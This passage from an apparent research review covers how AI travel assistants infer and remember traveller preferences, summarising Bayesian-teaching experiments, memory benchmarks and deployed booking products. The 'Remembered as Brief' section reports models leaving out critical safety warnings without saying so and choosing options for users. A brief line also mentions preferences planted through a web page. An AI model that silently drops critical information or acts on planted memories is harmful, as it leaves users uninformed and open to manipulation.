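| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 38% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian teaching | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian teaching | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian teaching | 68% | 36% |

The program improved four of the five untrained models. After Bayesian teaching, the language models did better on their own. Qwen became much better at recommending flights, but its stated beliefs stayed close to useless. So if an assistant shows clients a summary of their tastes, the summary may have little to do with how the assistant picks flights.

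Training a model on the exact assistant's best estimate of the weights, as well as its recommendations, can help. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma this way, it reached 78% by itself and 79% with the program, close to the exact assistant's 81%. The client can also read and correct the estimated weights. These results are for flights, where the features are easy to list. The program can't be used when nobody can write down all the features that matter.

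### Hotels, shopping and films

Training on flights also improved the models' recommendations of hotels, which differed in distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities. After five rounds, Gemma scored 37% without training, 53% after training on correct answers for flights, and 66% after Bayesian teaching. The exact assistant again reached 81%. The trained models also did fairly well on flights with up to eight features, including features absent from training.

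Online shopping was a harder test because the products had real titles and descriptions, and the simulated shoppers had goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. There are too many possible tastes to list, so no exact Bayesian assistant is available. Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% after Bayesian teaching on flights, compared with 84% after training directly on shopping. For Qwen, Bayesian teaching was not significantly better than training on correct answers (69% against 66%).

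All these tasks have the same form, with repeated menus and feedback after each recommendation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that also chose its own questions, using three tasks from the benchmark *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025): finding out a person's taste in films, working out hidden logic circuits and guessing a secret word. Training worked well on each task, but a model trained on two of them showed little skill on the third. The success with hotels may therefore depend largely on how closely hotels resemble flights.

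The film task is close to preference learning for travel. A simulated user has hidden weights on eight film attributes and picks the film they prefer from each of ten pairs. The model then recommends one of 40 new films. On a scale where 0 is the user's favourite and 0.5 is about what guessing gives, training improved the average recommendation from 0.50 to 0.10. The Bayesian program scored 0.07, and the best earlier result from a language model was 0.16.

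Li and colleagues got this result by training the model to write its estimate of the weights, then a score for every film, before recommending one. Models trained only on the questions and final recommendations learned to gather useful answers but often failed to turn them into a good recommendation. This again suggests that forming an estimate and using it are separate skills.

### Five hundred real travellers

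Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to play the traveller. Each person first rated their preference for each of the four features from 1 to 5, then chose from three flights in each of five rounds. The researchers told them to choose in line with their ratings and to think for at least 30 seconds before each choice. Only 60% of choices matched what the ratings implied, compared with 33% for random choices.

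The ratings probably account for some of the mismatch. Flights in the task cost $100 to $1,000 and take half an hour to 20 hours, so giving low prices and short flights the same rating implies valuing an hour at about $46. For someone who cares about both, the scale allows only two other values, about $23 and $92. A person who would pay $60 to save an hour therefore can't rate their preferences accurately, and may choose a flight that doesn't match their ratings without making a mistake.

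Every assistant did worse with the human participants than the exact and trained assistants did with simulated travellers. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start, because most people wanted similar things, such as a low price. When the researchers limited the simulated travellers to tastes that the participants had reported, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%, but it still didn't learn from choices. In a test on new menus, with answers based on the participants' ratings, untrained Gemma started ahead of the trained models and then got worse as it saw more choices. An assistant might therefore do best to rely on common tastes for a client's first trip, then switch to a method that learns from the client's choices.

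The trained models improved with each round and became more accurate than the exact assistant they had learned from, probably because the exact assistant makes no allowance for errors. If each choice independently had a 60% chance of matching a person's ratings, the weights implied by those ratings would fit all five choices only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Otherwise, the assistant would rely on other weights that happened to fit, or find none that did.

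The trained models imitate the exact assistant only roughly, and presumably a single odd choice doesn't make them rule anything out completely. Trained Gemma also did better than the exact assistant when simulated travellers chose the wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time, but worse when they made no errors.

The result is stronger evidence against the error-free assumption than against exact Bayesian calculation. If the assistant instead assumed that travellers pick their best flight 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time, one mismatch would cut the probability of a set of weights, relative to a set that fitted, to a third of its previous value instead of to zero. Qiu and colleagues didn't test such an assistant, so it remains unclear whether the language models would still do better.

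### Looking for beliefs inside a trained model

A model could make good recommendations without estimating the traveller's tastes. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for such estimates inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They counted a language model as a Bayesian decision maker only if it acted like one, represented the right beliefs, used those beliefs, and turned them into choices in the right way. These are their main results for Gemma.

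| Requirement | Measure | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like the exact assistant | Makes the same recommendation | 84% | 69% |
| Represents the right beliefs | Difference from the exact assistant's beliefs (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Uses its beliefs | Responds correctly when researchers alter a belief (never changing its answer scores 50%) | 77% | 52% |
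| Turns beliefs into choices correctly | Gain when a program chooses from the model's beliefs instead | 2 points | 9 points |

To test the second requirement, the researchers trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to read beliefs about the traveller from each model's internal activity. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both trained models, but hardly at all in the untrained one.

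The researchers also tested whether the beliefs that can be read from a model's internal activity affect its recommendations. They averaged this activity across the 500 conversations that pointed most strongly to one taste, such as a liking for short flights. They then blended the average into the model's activity in other conversations and checked whether its recommendation changed when the exact assistant's would have. The model trained on Bayesian guesses usually responded correctly, while the one trained on correct answers mostly did not. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the recommendations.

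For the last requirement, a program chose the flight using the beliefs read from each model. Its choices were barely better than those of the model trained on Bayesian guesses, so most of that model's remaining errors seem to come from imperfect beliefs. The other model had useful information that it wasn't using. Giving it beliefs from the better model raised its score on the third test from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%.

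Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model trained on Bayesian guesses fully meets the first two requirements and partly meets the other two. The evidence is strongest for Gemma. In Qwen, changing a belief barely affected recommendations, and the program improved both trained versions by similar amounts (7 and 6 points).

The paper also notes that the trained models look more decisive than the exact assistant. The model trained on Bayesian guesses gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the exact assistant. This doesn't necessarily mean the model is overconfident, because the 0.46 depends on a formula for converting scores into probabilities, and the assistant's choice was right 81% of the time. The comparison doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

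The model doesn't appear to keep a running estimate that it updates after each choice. When its attention was restricted so that it could work only that way, its agreement with the exact assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When it was allowed to combine all the past choices at the end, agreement fell only to 68%. An assistant built on such a model would need to store the past choices, or a written estimate, because there may be no single internal number to save for the next trip.

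### Evidence from newer models

Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason at length would do on the flight task. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) provides encouraging evidence from a simpler task, in which a model has to find the one biased button among four. With extended reasoning, models improved by an average of 40 percentage points as they received more evidence, about 29 points more than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. But success on the button task may not carry over to inferring preferences. GPT-4.1 Mini made clear use of the evidence in the button task without extended reasoning, yet it gained only two points over the five rounds of the flight task.

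When Arcanjo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B real people's earlier choices, its accuracy started lower than that of their explicit Bayesian learner but improved about as fast on three of the seven datasets. On the other four, it fell further behind. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash an eight-feature version of the flight task and let them ask questions after seeing five past choices. Across all their tasks, weighing each question's expected benefit against the user's effort matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This result supports asking questions when past choices leave doubt, but it doesn't measure how much the models learned from those choices.

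*PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes more recent models, but its simulated travellers state their preferences in conversation. In one task, the traveller wanted the cheapest American Airlines flight with one layover and lounge access. When the traveller used a neutral style, 18 of the 19 models in the main comparison recorded the matching flight. GPT-5.5 recorded a flight in 19 of its 67 first replies, before hearing any preferences, and 11 of those flights were wrong.

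The scores from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do. A short program can do the exact calculation for 624 travellers, so a model that can write and run code may not need to do the inference unaided. For real clients, the model would still have to decide which features and kinds of error to include in the calculation.

### Tastes that differ between trips

The flight task leaves out much of what makes real bookings hard to interpret. Four numbers describe each flight completely, and the menus are random. Price is unrelated to speed, so a flight can be both the fastest and the cheapest, which is less common in real searches. Random menus also avoid the bias that arises when an assistant selects options to match the preferences it has already inferred.

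The simulated travellers have fixed preferences, and the language model's instructions include this fact. If a real client valued time more on work trips than on holidays, the exact assistant would probably rule out both sets of weights after a few trips of each kind. The task doesn't include the purpose of each trip, so it can't be used to test whether a language model would notice the difference.

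Tsvilodub and colleagues also shuffled the order of the earlier choices and found that this did not significantly change how often the trained models agreed with the exact assistant. They count this as a success, which is right if a person's tastes are fixed but not if those tastes change.

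## Tests of assistants with long histories and stored memory

In the five-round flight task, a language model could read all of a traveller's choices at once. An assistant that books for the same person over several years has to store what it learns, and each way of storing it has drawbacks.

Suppose a traveller has booked twelve trips through an assistant. In March they said they had just had a baby, and in June they ask for a flight to Lisbon. The assistant could have stored its record in several formats.

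| Format | What the assistant keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every conversation, menu and booking | Nothing, but the model may overlook the parts that matter |
| Retrieved notes | Many separate notes, from which a search picks a few for each request | Notes that don't resemble the request |
| Written summary | A short text that a language model revises after each session | Whatever the model left out when revising |
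| Structured fields | Fixed entries, such as "seat: aisle" | Anything without a field, and the strength of each preference |
| Numerical weights | Estimates such as $46 an hour, with their uncertainty | Reasons, circumstances and features outside the formula |

A search for notes about flights to Lisbon will probably miss the remark about the baby. A summary will include the remark only if the model marked it in March as possibly relevant later. Numerical weights will reflect the baby only after it has affected several bookings.

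Weights show directly what the traveller would pay to save an hour, but an assistant that stores only the weights can't correct them. If it learns that an employer paid for three of the trips, it needs the original menus and bookings to re-estimate the weights. It is probably safest to archive the full record and derive the shorter formats from it, although a full record also exposes the most if it leaks.

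### Lasting wishes and wishes for one trip

OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026) is a developer tutorial on building a travel assistant with memory. Its example traveller has a profile of fixed fields, including loyalty status, visas, seat preference and whether tight connections are acceptable. The assistant also keeps dated notes in plain language, such as one saying that the traveller generally avoids checking bags on trips shorter than a week. It reads the profile and notes at the start of every session.

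New information first goes into a separate list of notes for the current session. If the traveller asks for a window seat on an overnight flight, the assistant books the window and leaves "aisle" in the profile. When entries conflict, the traveller's latest message takes precedence, then the session's notes, then the lasting profile and notes. After the session, the system moves notes that seem likely to apply to later trips into lasting memory, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions.

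OpenAI calls this merging the most error-prone stage. The system may discard something useful, turn a passing remark into a lasting preference, or keep notes that contradict each other. If it added the window seat to the lasting notes, for example, the traveller might get window seats on daytime flights too.

The tutorial advises against relying on retrieval for travel, because a search depends on how the traveller phrases a request and can miss a temporary exception. Fields with rules of precedence avoid both problems but don't help much with tradeoffs. The example stores recent trips, but its flight entry lists the airline, cabin, seat, layovers and bags without the price or the flights the traveller passed over. An assistant couldn't use such entries, however many it had, to estimate what the traveller would pay to save an hour. The notes also come only from what the traveller says, so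 they would miss a habit of paying more for shorter flights unless the traveller mentioned it.

### Memory across many everyday tasks

In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants could learn and use preferences in delivery orders, in-store purchases and travel booking. They wrote profiles for 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences in total, and a language model generated each user's history. The histories mix conversations with logs of searches, orders and reviews, and some of the material is unrelated to any preference. Preferences can appear, disappear or change between tasks. One user, a teacher in Sichuan, first prefers hotel rooms with a sea view and later prefers executive floors.

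The assistants had 66 tools across the three areas. GPT-4.1 played the user and graded the results against a checklist, and each assistant attempted every task four times. In one version, the assistant read the full history. In the others, it saw only a memory that a model had written and revised, or only records that a search had retrieved. These are average success rates for some of the models:

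| Model | Full history | Written memory | Retrieved records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.4% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0% | 23.1% | 20.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score. With the full history, it succeeded on all four attempts for 33.7% of tasks and on at least one attempt for 66.4%, so it often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. Extended reasoning did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 37.8% without it and 29.3% with it.

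Chen and colleagues write that most models did worse with memory than with the full history. Their results support this for retrieval, which lowered the score in 17 of 27 model configurations, but not for written memory, which raised it in 14 and lowered it in 13. Whether memory helped depended more on the strength of the model. The six highest-scoring configurations all did best with the full history, while many weaker ones did better with less to read.

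Even a perfect memory would have solved only a small part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models each user's true preferences, the average rose from 46.0% to 51.2% for Claude models and from 44.1% to 52.7% for DeepSeek models. Similarly, in the flight task, giving Gemma the exact assistant's beliefs barely improved its recommendations.

The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the errors of two DeepSeek models. Most errors came from failing to infer a preference or ignoring it, and the assistants often chose a popular or highly rated item instead of one that suited the user. The assistants did especially badly when they first had to find out a missing detail. For example, one user drinks strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon, and orders a coffee for a meeting without saying when it is, so the assistant has to find out the time. On tasks like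 this, Claude models averaged 27.4%.

Average scores also tended to fall over each user's first ten tasks, as the histories grew. This is a concern for an assistant whose record is supposed to become more useful with every trip.

### Updating after a change in the person's life

Some users in VitaBench 2.0 announce a change in preference, such as wanting watermelon flavour in their fruit tea from now on. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that follow an event in the user's life. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference. One simulated user likes philosophical discussion in the style of Socrates, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice. The model reads six months of conversation, averaging about 163,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and picks from five replies the one that suits the user now. If the preference has changed,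 one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 52.8% correctly, the most of 25 models. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall that low because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

Li and colleagues emphasise that models failed to update when preferences changed. This pattern appears in all 25 models, but the effect is small. The outdated reply made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for preferences that had changed than for those that hadn't. Most of the errors must therefore have other causes, such as failing to find or apply a preference that had stayed the same.

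A smaller experiment with newer models gives clearer evidence about how models update preferences. For 200 questions, the researchers removed everything except the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% with this short history and 28.5% with the full one, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0% and 63.5%. Removing the irrelevant text didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Even with the relevant conversations, the models often failed to infer how the event had changed the preference.

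Accuracy fell when the models worked from shorter memories. When the two models wrote notes on the relevant conversations and answered from those notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%. Retrieval also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences, from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same amount of text at random would have found it for 22.1%. The remark about the baby doesn't mention flights, so it would be hard to find for the same reason.

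The intended answer is not always obvious to people either. Three annotators read the old preference and the conversation about the event, then chose among five possible new preferences. Their majority choice matched the intended answer in 86.7% of 60 cases. A traveller with a new baby might want nonstop flights, or cheaper ones because money is tight. An assistant that hears such news should probably ask before changing its estimates.

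The researchers also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to see how often life events change preferences. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. For 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these shifts are probably noise, since people's ratings can vary without any event. Most events brought no such broad shift, so an assistant that discarded what it had learned about a person after every event would usually lose useful evidence.

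### Carrying a preference over to a new kind of decision

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether models would use a person's past choices to fill in a detail missing from a new request. For example, a traveller who had booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car might ask for a flight without naming a class, and the model would have to infer economy. The researchers built 459 histories, averaging about 15 sessions each, and paired them with 4,695 such incomplete requests.

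The table shows scores for requests that gave no other clues, averaged over five models, from GPT-5 to the small Qwen3-8B. The scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model fills in a value incorrectly or leaves it out.

| Memory | Value appeared several times | Value appeared once | Value never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Retrieved passages | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
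| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| LangMem (structured profile) | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 |
| A-MEM (evolving notes) | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE (verified hypothesis) | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

Yoon and colleagues designed the last method, PREFINE. After each session, a language model writes a short hypothesis about what the user prefers. A verifier checks whether the hypothesis fits the whole record so far and is general enough to guide later choices. If it fails, the model revises it using the verifier's comments, up to five times. The test of fit resembles the likelihood in Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis has to fit the earlier choices as well as the latest one.

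In a test with three of the smaller models, the method scored 57.9 with the check. A version that only wrote hypotheses scored 21.5, and rewriting them five times without a check lowered the score to 13.4. The final hypotheses included at least one of the correct preferences in 82.8% of histories and added only 26 tokens to each request.

The researchers assembled their users from existing collections of dialogues, and many of the histories combine conversations from different people. They also defined a preference for low cost as one that carries over from restaurants to flights, though a real person might eat cheaply to afford business class. The earlier finding that people value time differently in everyday travel and in choosing where to live is another reason to be cautious about assuming that preferences carry over.

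### Preferences that depend on the occasion

If a traveller wants speed on work trips and low fares on holidays, the assistant must apply the right preference to each trip. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 756 simulated histories, each containing eight earlier conversations. In its example, a researcher writing a paper wants to focus on classical methods with one collaborator and computational methods with another. The new request mentions one of them, and the model has to work out which preference applies.

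Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of ten models. About 49% of what it inferred was correct, and it found about 65% of what it should have, for a combined score of 55.8 out of 100. Its score rose to 76.3 when the researchers gave it only the conversations that reflected the relevant preference. Much of the difficulty was therefore in deciding which past occasions were relevant. Of 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% drew on the wrong occasion.

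Most models did better when a preference had reversed over time than when two occasions called for opposite preferences. Kim and colleagues explain that models gave priority to the most recent conversations, where the current preference tends to appear after a reversal. After four work trips in a row, the same tendency could mislead a travel assistant into recommending a fast, expensive flight for a holiday.

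As in VitaBench 2.0, shorter memories mostly helped weaker models. Summaries of earlier conversations raised the score of the smallest model, Mistral 7B, by 13 points, but slightly lowered the scores of reasoning models.

Supplying the true preference raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in CUPID from 7.2 to 9.6 out of 10, a much larger gain than the Claude models made in VitaBench 2.0. This is probably because writing a reply that meets a stated standard is easier than using tools to find an option that fits several preferences. Booking a trip is more like the second task. All ten models tested in CUPID date from early 2025 or before, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

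### Telling different kinds of change apart

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) compared memory systems on four patterns of change in a user's preferences, using 96 simulated users and conversations of 12 to 20 turns. In sudden change, the user replaces a preference in a single statement. In gradual change, the shift emerges over three to five pieces of evidence. In recurring change, the user goes back and forth between two earlier preferences. In a context switch, two preferences hold at the same time in different areas of life.

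The table gives each system's regret, which measures how much worse its chosen reply was than the ideal one. Across all four patterns, a system that ignored the user scored 0.44, and one that could see the user's true state scored 0.08.

| Memory system | Sudden | Gradual | Recurring | Context switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed summary | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Retrieval that favours recent statements | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
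| New statements overwrite old ones | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| CAPTURE | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

CAPTURE keeps lasting, contextual and temporary beliefs in separate layers that fade at different speeds. When the user says something new, the system can revise an old belief, limit it to one situation, wait for confirmation or ask the user. Favouring recent statements worked just as well for sudden changes, where the latest statement is correct, but CAPTURE's advantage was larger for the other patterns. In context switches, it limited the old belief to one situation 71% of the time, compared with 4% for the system that overwrites old beliefs.

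A travel assistant could also separate lasting beliefs from contextual ones, but its confidence in them would need to fade at different rates than in CAPTURE. CAPTURE's confidence in a lasting belief falls by about 1% a day without new evidence, and in a contextual belief by about 10%. After six months without a trip, about 17% of the confidence in a lasting belief would remain, and almost none in a contextual belief such as a liking for cheap holiday flights. These rates suit someone who talks to an assistant every few days. For someone who flies twice a year, it would make more sense for confidence to fade with the number of trips than with the number of days.

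Hossain and colleagues trained CAPTURE on conversations from the same kind of generator as the test, which may have favoured it. They also replayed histories collected from 40 real people over two to three weeks. Participants, who did not know which system had produced each reply, rated CAPTURE's replies 4.1 out of 5 on average and the overwriting system's 3.8. CAPTURE's advantage therefore also appeared with real histories, though it was small and the histories were short.

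### What real people's records add

The main scores in all of these tests come from simulated users or, in the tool-calling study, from users assembled from other dialogues. A simulated user's preference is known because someone wrote it down and then produced conversations that reveal it. Real people may have no exact preference, or may book differently from how they talk, so success with simulated users is weak evidence that an assistant would understand real ones. Failure is more informative, because a model that misses deliberate clues will probably also miss the fainter ones in a real record.

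*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JARVIS-Bench, a benchmark that uses records collected from 42 people. Participants logged their meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the models had to predict their answers.

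The 54 models averaged 34.8% accuracy without any information about the person, 47.2% with the full log, and about 51% with the log and a personal profile. The best model reached 55.0% using the log alone. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%, the highest score in any condition, but it also had a vague summary of the person's survey answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that behaviour contributes much more than a profile does. This may be right, but they added the profile after the log, which could already have contained much of the same information. A larger concern is that language models wrote about half the events in the logs to fill gaps, and some of these synthetic events contain clues to the person's survey answers. When the researchers removed the synthetic events for four models, accuracy with the full log fell by 2 to 11 points. The log had improved average accuracy by about 12 points, so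 the real events may account for most of the gain in some models and very little of it in others.

The researchers also kept only the events from one area of life and tested three sizes of GPT-5 on questions about that area. Accuracy rose by more than ten points for commuting and travel, leisure, shopping, and work or study. This shows that records from one area help with questions about the same area. It does not show that records from one area, such as restaurant choices, help predict choices in another, such as flights.

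The survey answers are stated preferences, so the benchmark tests how well a log predicts what people report about themselves, not what they will book. A month of records will also contain few flights for most people. A benchmark closer to a booking assistant's work would follow real travellers for several years, record all the options they were shown, and test whether models can predict their next choice.

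### When a remembered preference does harm

An assistant may apply a correctly stored preference to questions the user never had in mind. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this by adding one line to the memory of five language models, saying that the user prefers short, simple answers. The models then answered 100 everyday questions for which some information was critical. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide.

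The last column of the table covers 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities. Without the stored preference, the models picked an option for the user in at most 3% of their answers to these questions.

| Model | Critical information missing, no stored preference | Missing, with stored preference | Picked an option for the user, with stored preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
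| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

When the models left out something critical under the stored preference for short answers, they gave no sign of it in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. One question was whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children. With the stored preference, Gemini recommended the train because it has a lower carbon footprint and is usually easier with children. But a preference for short answers doesn't show how the user weighs carbon, price and travel time. An assistant with a good user model could have justified a recommendation, whereas Gemini only left the tradeoff out of its answer.

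Shorter answers accounted for most of the lost information. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across models and several kinds of stored preference or trait, answers missed critical information 14 percentage points more often than when nothing was stored. The difference was only 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. Models may also store preferences that the user never expressed, including ones planted in a web page.

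Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder version, where the memory also described the user as anxious and the user asked for a simple answer. An instruction to include all important information and mention any omitted details reduced unannounced omissions to between 2% and 8% of answers, but much of the information was still missing. Gemini left out something critical in 58% of its answers, compared with 68% without the instruction.

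The other remedy worked better for four of the five models. The model first listed what the user needed to know, without looking at the stored preferences, and then wrote a simple answer that had to include those points. This lowered Gemini's rate to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%. DeepSeek also picked an option for the user less often, with the rate falling from 60% to 15%. A travel assistant could likewise check for problems such as a transit visa requirement or a connection on separate tickets before it applies a preference for short answers or low fares.

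The study measured omissions but did not show that they harm people. Language models wrote, checked and graded the material, and Cahyono was the only person to review the questions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, regardless of what the memory contained. A capable model can fill in a missing warning from its own knowledge, but a traveller who has never heard of transit visas may not find out about them before reaching the airport.

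## What travel companies and AI developers have put into use

By late 2026, travellers could plan and book trips through assistants from travel companies and AI developers. The companies advertise personal recommendations but have published little about how their products weigh price against time or comfort.

### Assistants from travel companies

Lola launched at the end of September 2026. *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026) links it to Booking.com, and the travel news outlet Skift specifies that it is a startup within the parent company, Booking Holdings. The people behind it are Steve Hafner and Paul English, who founded the fare-comparison site Kayak, according to Skift. *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (24matins, 2026) says that a person chats with Lola in ordinary language. Lola asks follow-up questions, refines its suggestions,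 and books hotels, restaurants, activities or a whole trip at live prices. Its offers come from Booking.com, Agoda, Priceline, Kayak and other companies.

In that description, all of Lola's learning happens within a conversation. 24matins mentions no lasting profile, no use of earlier bookings and no way to correct what Lola has inferred. Lola is free, but subscriptions at about $5 and $25 a month offer benefits such as discounts of up to 15% on four- and five-star hotels. If Lola does learn from purchases, it will need to allow for these discounts, as with loyalty points. It will also need to recognise bookings it made by mistake, because they aren't evidence of what the traveller prefers. 24matins recounts how another AI concierge booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for someone going to Naples, Italy.

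Agoda, another Booking Holdings company, began testing its own assistant in September and had extended it to 21 markets by November. Agoda (2026) says that OpenAI models run the conversation and that the assistant "retains preferences and trip context as the plan develops". This describes memory while a user plans a trip. The announcement doesn't mention past bookings, explain how preferences affect the ranking of options, or describe any way to view or delete what the assistant has stored.

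Agoda also reports that people who used the test version were more likely to book several kinds of product together, such as a hotel and a flight. It gives no figures, and people planning a whole trip may have been more likely to open the assistant. The bookings also don't show whether the recommendations suited anyone.

In December, Agoda added a planning screen that shows a traveller's bookings alongside hotels, flights and activities they have saved but not booked (Lagonsin, 2026, *Agoda launches AI trip planner canvas in mobile app*). This list could be very useful for learning tradeoffs because it includes options the traveller seriously considered and then passed over.

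Booking Holdings also plans to invest $100 million in a new company, Vayo (2026), which launched in a private test in October. Bishop (2026), in *Booking Holdings unveils AI travel startup Vayo, based in Seattle*, describes Vayo as a bet that agents built for travel can plan and manage trips better than general assistants from companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Outsiders can't check whether they do while the test is private.

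### Memory in general assistants

OpenAI's ChatGPT stores short notes called saved memories, which users can read and delete one by one. Since April 2025, it has also been able to use a user's past conversations. OpenAI introduced this second feature without a list of what ChatGPT had picked up from those conversations, though users could switch the feature off. Anthropic's Claude writes a summary of what it has learned from past conversations, which the user can read and edit.

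Google's Gemini came closest to learning from past trips. In January 2026, Google began letting some users connect it to their Gmail, photos, and YouTube and search histories. In the announcement, Google describes a family holiday that Gemini planned using earlier trips it found in e-mails and photos. Google also warns that Gemini may misread such evidence, for example by concluding from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that someone loves golf, when they only go because their son plays. Users can correct Gemini in conversation, for instance by telling it that they prefer window seats.

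| Product | What it draws on | Stated or inferred | User controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lola | The current conversation | Mostly stated | None reported at launch |
| Agoda's assistant | Preferences and context from planning the trip | Not disclosed | None in the launch announcement |
| ChatGPT | Saved memories and past conversations | Both | Read and delete saved memories, switch memory off |
| Claude | A written summary of past conversations | Both | Read and edit the summary |
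| Gemini | Conversations and linked Google accounts | Both | Choose which accounts to link, correct it in conversation |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe these features in terms of facts and text. None of them says its assistant estimates how much a user would pay for a window seat or a shorter flight.

### Who sees which bookings

Booking sites, airlines and general assistants each have only part of a traveller's record. A booking site has the searches and sales on its own pages. An airline has the tickets for its own flights, including those that agencies sell, but not the rival flights the traveller compared. A general assistant can use its conversations with the traveller and any accounts they have linked.

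Some companies are linking these records. In October 2026, Agoda connected its assistant to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, so people can find and book Agoda hotels in Muse.

On 11 November, United Airlines instead barred personal AI agents it hasn't authorised from using its website or app, or reaching it through travel agencies and price-comparison sites (*United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). United's stated reasons are that sharing a password exposes personal data and that an agent might spend money or miles by mistake. An agent might also break federal rules, because a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain nothing dangerous.

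United Airlines' ban on AI agents booking flights affects products that many people already use. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) gives Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt, who thinks United doesn't want another powerful intermediary between it and its customers, or the cost of answering a surge of automated searches. Schlappig's *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (2026) adds that the ban's broad wording could also affect tools that search for flights bookable with miles.

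A ban like this limits what an assistant can book and can also distort its estimates. Suppose United has the only nonstop flight on a route. On six of ten trips, a traveller is in a hurry, values an hour at $70 and books the nonstop in United's app. On the other four, they value an hour at $25 and let the assistant book a slower flight. Their average is $52 an hour, but the assistant sees only the four unhurried trips and will infer about $25. More trips won't correct this, because the hurried ones will still be missing. The traveller could forward the receipts, which would at least show the assistant that its record is incomplete.

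### When the seller knows what a customer would pay

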